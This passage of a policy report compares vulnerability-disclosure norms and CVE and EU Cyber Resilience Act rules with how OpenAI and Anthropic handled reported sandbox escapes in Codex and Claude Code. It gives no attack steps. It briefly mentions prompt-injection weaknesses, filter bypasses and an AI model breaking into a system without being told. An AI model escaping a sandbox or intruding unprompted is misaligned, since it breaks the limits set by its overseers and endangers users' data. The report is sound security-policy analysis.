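The people who find flaws or pass them on set the disclosure deadlines. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, forwards reports to vendors and normally publishes after 45 days. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows it to publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws, gives vendors 90 days under its *90+30 policy*. If they ship a fix in time,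 the team waits another 30 days before publishing so that users can install the fix. Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* and VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* both allow 120 days, and VulnCheck grants no extensions.

| Organisation | Usual deadline | When it would have expired for the Codex flaw reported on February 24, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | April 10 |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days | May 25 |
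| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days | June 24 |
| VulnCheck | 120 days | June 24 |

The Initiative published that flaw on April 28, long before its own deadline. OpenAI had already rejected the report, so there was little reason to wait. The Initiative promises that no flaw will be "kept quiet" because a vendor doesn't want to deal with it, and VulnCheck warns that its own disclosure timeline may no longer apply if a vendor declines both to fix a flaw and to issue an advisory.

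Google's Project Zero also announced a trial in which it names the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of filing each report, without technical details (Willis, 2025). The trial was still running on November 3, 2026, when the team listed six reports from that year whose deadlines had passed without a fix. Five of them concerned Google's own Android software and Pixel phones. OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to publish anything comparable about the reports they receive.

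### Evidence without a demonstration

Under the ISO standards, a report describes a potential vulnerability, and the vendor is responsible for verifying it. CERT/CC doesn't require a working exploit either, although it may decline a case depending on the flaw's scope and severity and on whether it can help. Project Zero and the Zero Day Initiative mostly describe what they send to vendors. For example, Google Project Zero (2019) promises a detailed technical description. These commitments are the minimum that expert finders volunteer, and they don't establish what a vendor may require from a reporter it doesn't know.

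The CVE rules are the most favourable to someone who has only an indicator. Their standard is reasonable evidence, and if the assigner still can't decide after a good-faith effort, the CVE Program recommends assigning an identifier anyway so that people can discuss the problem under one name. Anthropic's bounty rules are less favourable because they require a working demonstration.

The two sets of rules serve different purposes, though. Assigning an identifier takes little work, and the rules let assigners mark a record as disputed or reject it later. Checking a bounty report takes hours, and a company can't easily recover a bounty it has paid. A lab that declines to pay for an indicator is therefore within the norms. Declining to investigate as well is harder to reconcile with the ISO standards, particularly when only the lab can search the records that hold the missing evidence.

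A researcher in that position can take the report to CERT/CC, which will contact the vendor for them if it accepts the case. Many of the researchers Longpre and colleagues consulted for FLARE-AI didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's own channels, and even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC. CERT/CC advises people to consider the legal effect of any non-disclosure agreement before they report. Someone who has already accepted a bounty platform's confidentiality terms may have less freedom to bring in a coordinator.

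### Who assigns a CVE?

The CVE Program authorises companies, coordinators and research groups to assign identifiers to vulnerabilities, each within a stated scope. The vendor usually gets the first chance to assign one, and OpenAI is authorised to do so for its own products.

A vendor can't keep a public flaw out of the catalogue just by refusing to issue an identifier. If it declines, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must judge whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, the Root has another assigner issue the identifier. Guan could have tried this for Claude Code's March flaw after he published, although it isn't known whether he did. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that Europe now has its own Root, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, which has begun appointing assigners.

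For a flaw that isn't public yet, the route to a CVE identifier depends on what the vendor disputes. If the vendor denies that a vulnerability exists, the researcher has to go through a formal dispute. If it agrees but doesn't want to assign an identifier, the researcher can ask an assigner of last resort. A rule added in August 2026 requires assigners to accept requests without terms that would obstruct publishing the record. A lab that took requests only through a bounty with strict confidentiality terms would presumably lose its right of first refusal. OpenAI gives a separate email address for questions about CVEs, which may be enough to satisfy the rule.

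OpenAI's policy fits the CVE rules less well on hosted services. The rules cover cloud products and have a special tag for those that exist only as hosted services, but OpenAI says it will "generally not reserve a CVE ID for server-side issues". Under the rules, significant harm is a reason to assign an ID even when users don't have to do anything, and a flaw that let one ChatGPT user read another's files would surely qualify. OpenAI could answer that its real test is whether users have to act. The word "generally" also leaves it room for exceptions.

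A less obvious gap concerns flaws that a lab finds itself, as Anthropic's staff did with the March flaw in Claude Code. OpenAI's policy covers only flaws discovered outside its standard internal security processes, but a flaw affects users in the same way whoever finds it. If labs' own AI tools start to find most of their flaws, a policy limited to outsiders' discoveries will cover a shrinking share of them.

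The rules support Anthropic's refusal to give Claude Code its own CVE for the November 2025 flaw in a shared library, because assigners must not issue a second identifier for products that share the same vulnerable code. An earlier version, effective from May 14, 2025, was in force at the time, and the revision history lists no change on this point. But the current rules also recommend that a product's advisory refer to the library's CVE, which implies that the product's maker will publish an advisory.

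Anthropic's handling of the March flaw is harder to defend, because the company pointed to a code change that anyone could view. VulnCheck treats any published patch as public disclosure. If Anthropic agrees, the flaw became public on March 27, and the CVE rules recommend an identifier for a public flaw. If Anthropic disagrees, it hadn't disclosed the flaw to anyone.

### Practice against norm

The table sets four documented reports beside what the norms ask.

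| Step | Norm | Codex, 2025 | Codex, 2026 | Claude Code, March 2026 flaw | Claude Cowork, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Within days | Date not public | Next day | Date not public | Date not public |
| Assessment | Vendor verifies the flaw | Accepted | Reproduced on day 41, rejected on day 48 | Duplicate of an internal finding | Informative |
| Fix | Within the finder's deadline | Yes | None known | Before the report, by Anthropic's account | None known for the local version |
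| Credit | Yes, unless the finder declines | Yes | From the Initiative | None known | None known |
| Advisory | Yes, if users need to act | Yes | From the Initiative only | None | None known |
| CVE | Yes, for a public vulnerability | Yes | None known from OpenAI | None | None for the escape itself |
| Freedom to publish | After a fix or a deadline | No dispute known | Published on day 63 | Published 47 days after the report | Published after closure |

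The labs did worst on the norms about telling users. OpenAI also took almost all of CERT/CC's 45-day disclosure period just to reproduce the 2026 Codex flaw. Still, researchers write long public accounts mainly when something has gone wrong, so these four cases probably make the labs look worse than they usually are. OpenAI's handling of the 2025 Codex report met every norm that can be checked against the public record.

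Nobody in these cases seems to have published recklessly. Guan waited 50 days after the date Anthropic says it shipped the fix, while Anthropic will generally wait only 30 days before publishing full details of a flaw in someone else's software.

### When the lab is the one reporting

Both labs now look for flaws in other people's software, increasingly with their own models, and both have published rules for reporting them. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the company's current 90-day deadline for flaws it reports from January 1, 2027. Anthropic will then aim to share details of critical and high-severity flaws after 30 days and of other flaws after 45 days, or as soon as there is a patch. It may add 14 days for a maintainer who is making progress.

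| | When Anthropic reports a flaw | When someone reports a flaw to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a fix | 30 or 45 days from January 2027 | "Promptly", with no number |
| Permission to publish | Not needed once the time runs out | Written confirmation from Anthropic |
| If the other side doesn't reply | An outside coordinator after 15 days | No route given |
| Evidence | Human review in most cases, and a suggested patch where possible | A working proof of concept |

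Some of this difference is normal, since finders set nearly all the deadlines in this field and vendors rarely promise outside researchers a date. Anthropic is also consistent about severity, since it generally defers to the maintainer's view when it is the finder. But it can't easily defend asking outsiders to wait indefinitely for permission to publish when it wouldn't accept that condition itself. A researcher who gave Anthropic 30 days and then published would be copying Anthropic's own policy, but would break its bounty rules and might lose safe harbour.

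Thirty days may be too short. CERT/CC considers 45 days a tough deadline for a large organisation and argues that "making it shorter won't realistically help the problem." Project Zero's list supports this. Of the 57 reports from 2026 that it had closed by early November, vendors dealt with 19 within 30 days and 29 within 45, and only three took more than 90. Most of those vendors were large companies making phones and operating systems, whereas many of Anthropic's reports go to volunteers. But a long wait is more dangerous than it used to be, because attackers may soon find the same flaws with similar models.

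Maintainers appear to be struggling to keep up with Anthropic's reports. Anthropic says that by November 2 it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of 629 that maintainers had patched. It also says it tries to agree on a pace with each project, which should help.

Anthropic also holds its own reports to a looser standard of proof than it sets for outsiders. Outside security firms reproduced and confirmed 1,862 of those flaws before they went to maintainers. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, without that outside check, and warns that some may be false positives. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, and Anthropic's staff may have reviewed others. But an outside researcher who sent Anthropic an unconfirmed AI finding would risk having the report closed as Not Applicable and getting a lower reputation score.

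Anthropic is more open about these findings than most finders. It publishes a ledger with a hash of each one, a short code calculated from the finding's details that can't be used to recover them. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches. About three weeks after the launch, Garrity complained in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that ten findings were past the 90-day deadline and still secret. He also found the policy confusing, because Anthropic promised details after a patch in one place and specified a 45-day wait in another. The ledger has since grown a good deal and now includes a CVE that Garrity had noticed was missing.

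The same method could settle arguments about duplicate reports. If Anthropic listed a hash whenever its staff found a flaw in Claude Code, it could later prove to a researcher like Guan that it had found the flaw first. This would work only if readers knew when Anthropic published the hash. The dates in the current ledger come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the public listing.

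OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no strict timeline. OpenAI includes a demonstration "where possible" and usually publishes only with the vendor's consent. But it reserves the right to publish without consent for several reasons, including that the vendor is unlikely to take appropriate action.

OpenAI also says it generally won't take part in bug bounties when it reports a flaw to another vendor, and prefers to email the vendor's security address. Yet it refers people who report flaws in its own products to its bounty rules. OpenAI first rejected the Zero Day Initiative's 2026 Codex report as outside its bounty's scope, although the Initiative doesn't take bounties either. If another company had rejected a report from OpenAI for that reason, OpenAI's policy would probably have allowed OpenAI to publish the flaw.

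Anthropic's Project Glasswing, launched in April 2026, lets about 50 large companies and operators of critical infrastructure use its models to look for flaws. At first Anthropic required them to keep some findings inside the programme. Quartz (2026) reports that it dropped this requirement in May under pressure, including a letter from US representative Josh Gottheimer arguing that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks. The same argument applies equally to a researcher who has found an unpatched hole in a lab's own sandbox.

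### Do AI products need different rules?

The labs could say that these norms suit software people install on their own computers, and that AI services differ in ways that matter.

A lab can repair a hosted sandbox for every customer at once. Nobody has to install anything, so Project Zero's extra 30 days are unnecessary, and the lab has a reason to publish sooner after the fix. Customers may still need to know whether anyone could have read their files before the repair. Hosted sandboxes also contain components that other companies use, and repairing one company's servers doesn't protect the others. Anthropic's ledger, for example, includes flaws with CVEs in Firecracker, the virtual machine software behind Vercel's sandbox, and in runc, which many companies use to run containers.

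Models behave unpredictably, which makes some flaws hard to reproduce or call fixed. Piao and colleagues describe a debate between people who think this makes AI vulnerabilities a special case and people who care only about the outcome, such as whether private data leaked. The second view seems right for sandboxes, because the boundary should hold whatever the model does. Existing norms also cover partial fixes. If a lab cuts an attack's success rate from 50% to 2%, the CVE rules allow either a new identifier for the remaining weakness or continued use of the old one. The Zero Day Initiative gives vendors 30, 60 or 90 days to replace a faulty patch, depending on the danger. A lab may fairly ask for extra time to measure a success rate, but it can still agree to a date.

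Disclosure norms are hardest to apply to a weakness that nobody knows how to repair, such as prompt injection, because a deadline can't produce a fix and publishing a reliable attack could help criminals for years. But the norms have never depended on a fix, since CERT/CC publishes whether or not there is a patch, and the CVE rules recommend an identifier even when no fix is available. Users can still switch off a feature or keep an agent away from passwords. To do this, they need to know which product and settings are affected, and a lab can tell them that without publishing the attack.

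Labs wouldn't have to issue a CVE for every prompt that gets past a filter. The CVE Program recommends against treating a bypass of an inherently imperfect detection technique as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or contains a specific flaw. That guidance would normally exclude a filter's failure to catch some malicious instructions, but not a sandbox's failure to enforce a file limit.

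### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

All of these norms are voluntary, but EU law now requires some of the same steps for some products. The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU. Since September 11, 2026, makers of these products have had to report any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting and any severe incident that affects a product's security. This duty also applies to products already on sale. The maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited flaw, a final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, and the maker must also inform affected users.

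How far this reaches depends on the kind of sandbox:

| Sandbox | Does the Act reach it? |
|---|---|
| Local, as in Codex or Claude Code | Very probably, along with any of the lab's servers that the tool needs in order to work |
| Hosted, behind a chatbot | Probably, if it supports an app that the lab supplies; a service that people use only through a browser mostly falls outside |
| Internal | No, because the lab doesn't supply it to anyone |

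Publishing the source code wouldn't exempt a lab's coding agent, because the Act spares open-source software only when the supplier isn't acting commercially.

The reporting duty would have made little difference to the four cases in the earlier table, even if it had applied at the time. It applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw, and good-faith research doesn't count. Nobody has reported such an attack in any of the four. No one has yet tested whether an AI model that breaks into a system without being told to would count as a malicious actor.

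The Act's wider duties, due to apply from December 11, 2027, matter more for sandbox reports. Makers will need a coordinated disclosure policy. After releasing a security update, they will have to publish a description of the flaw, its severity, the affected products and what users should do. They may delay publication, with good reason, until users have had a chance to install the update. A silent fix like the one for Claude Code's March flaw would then be hard to defend. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.
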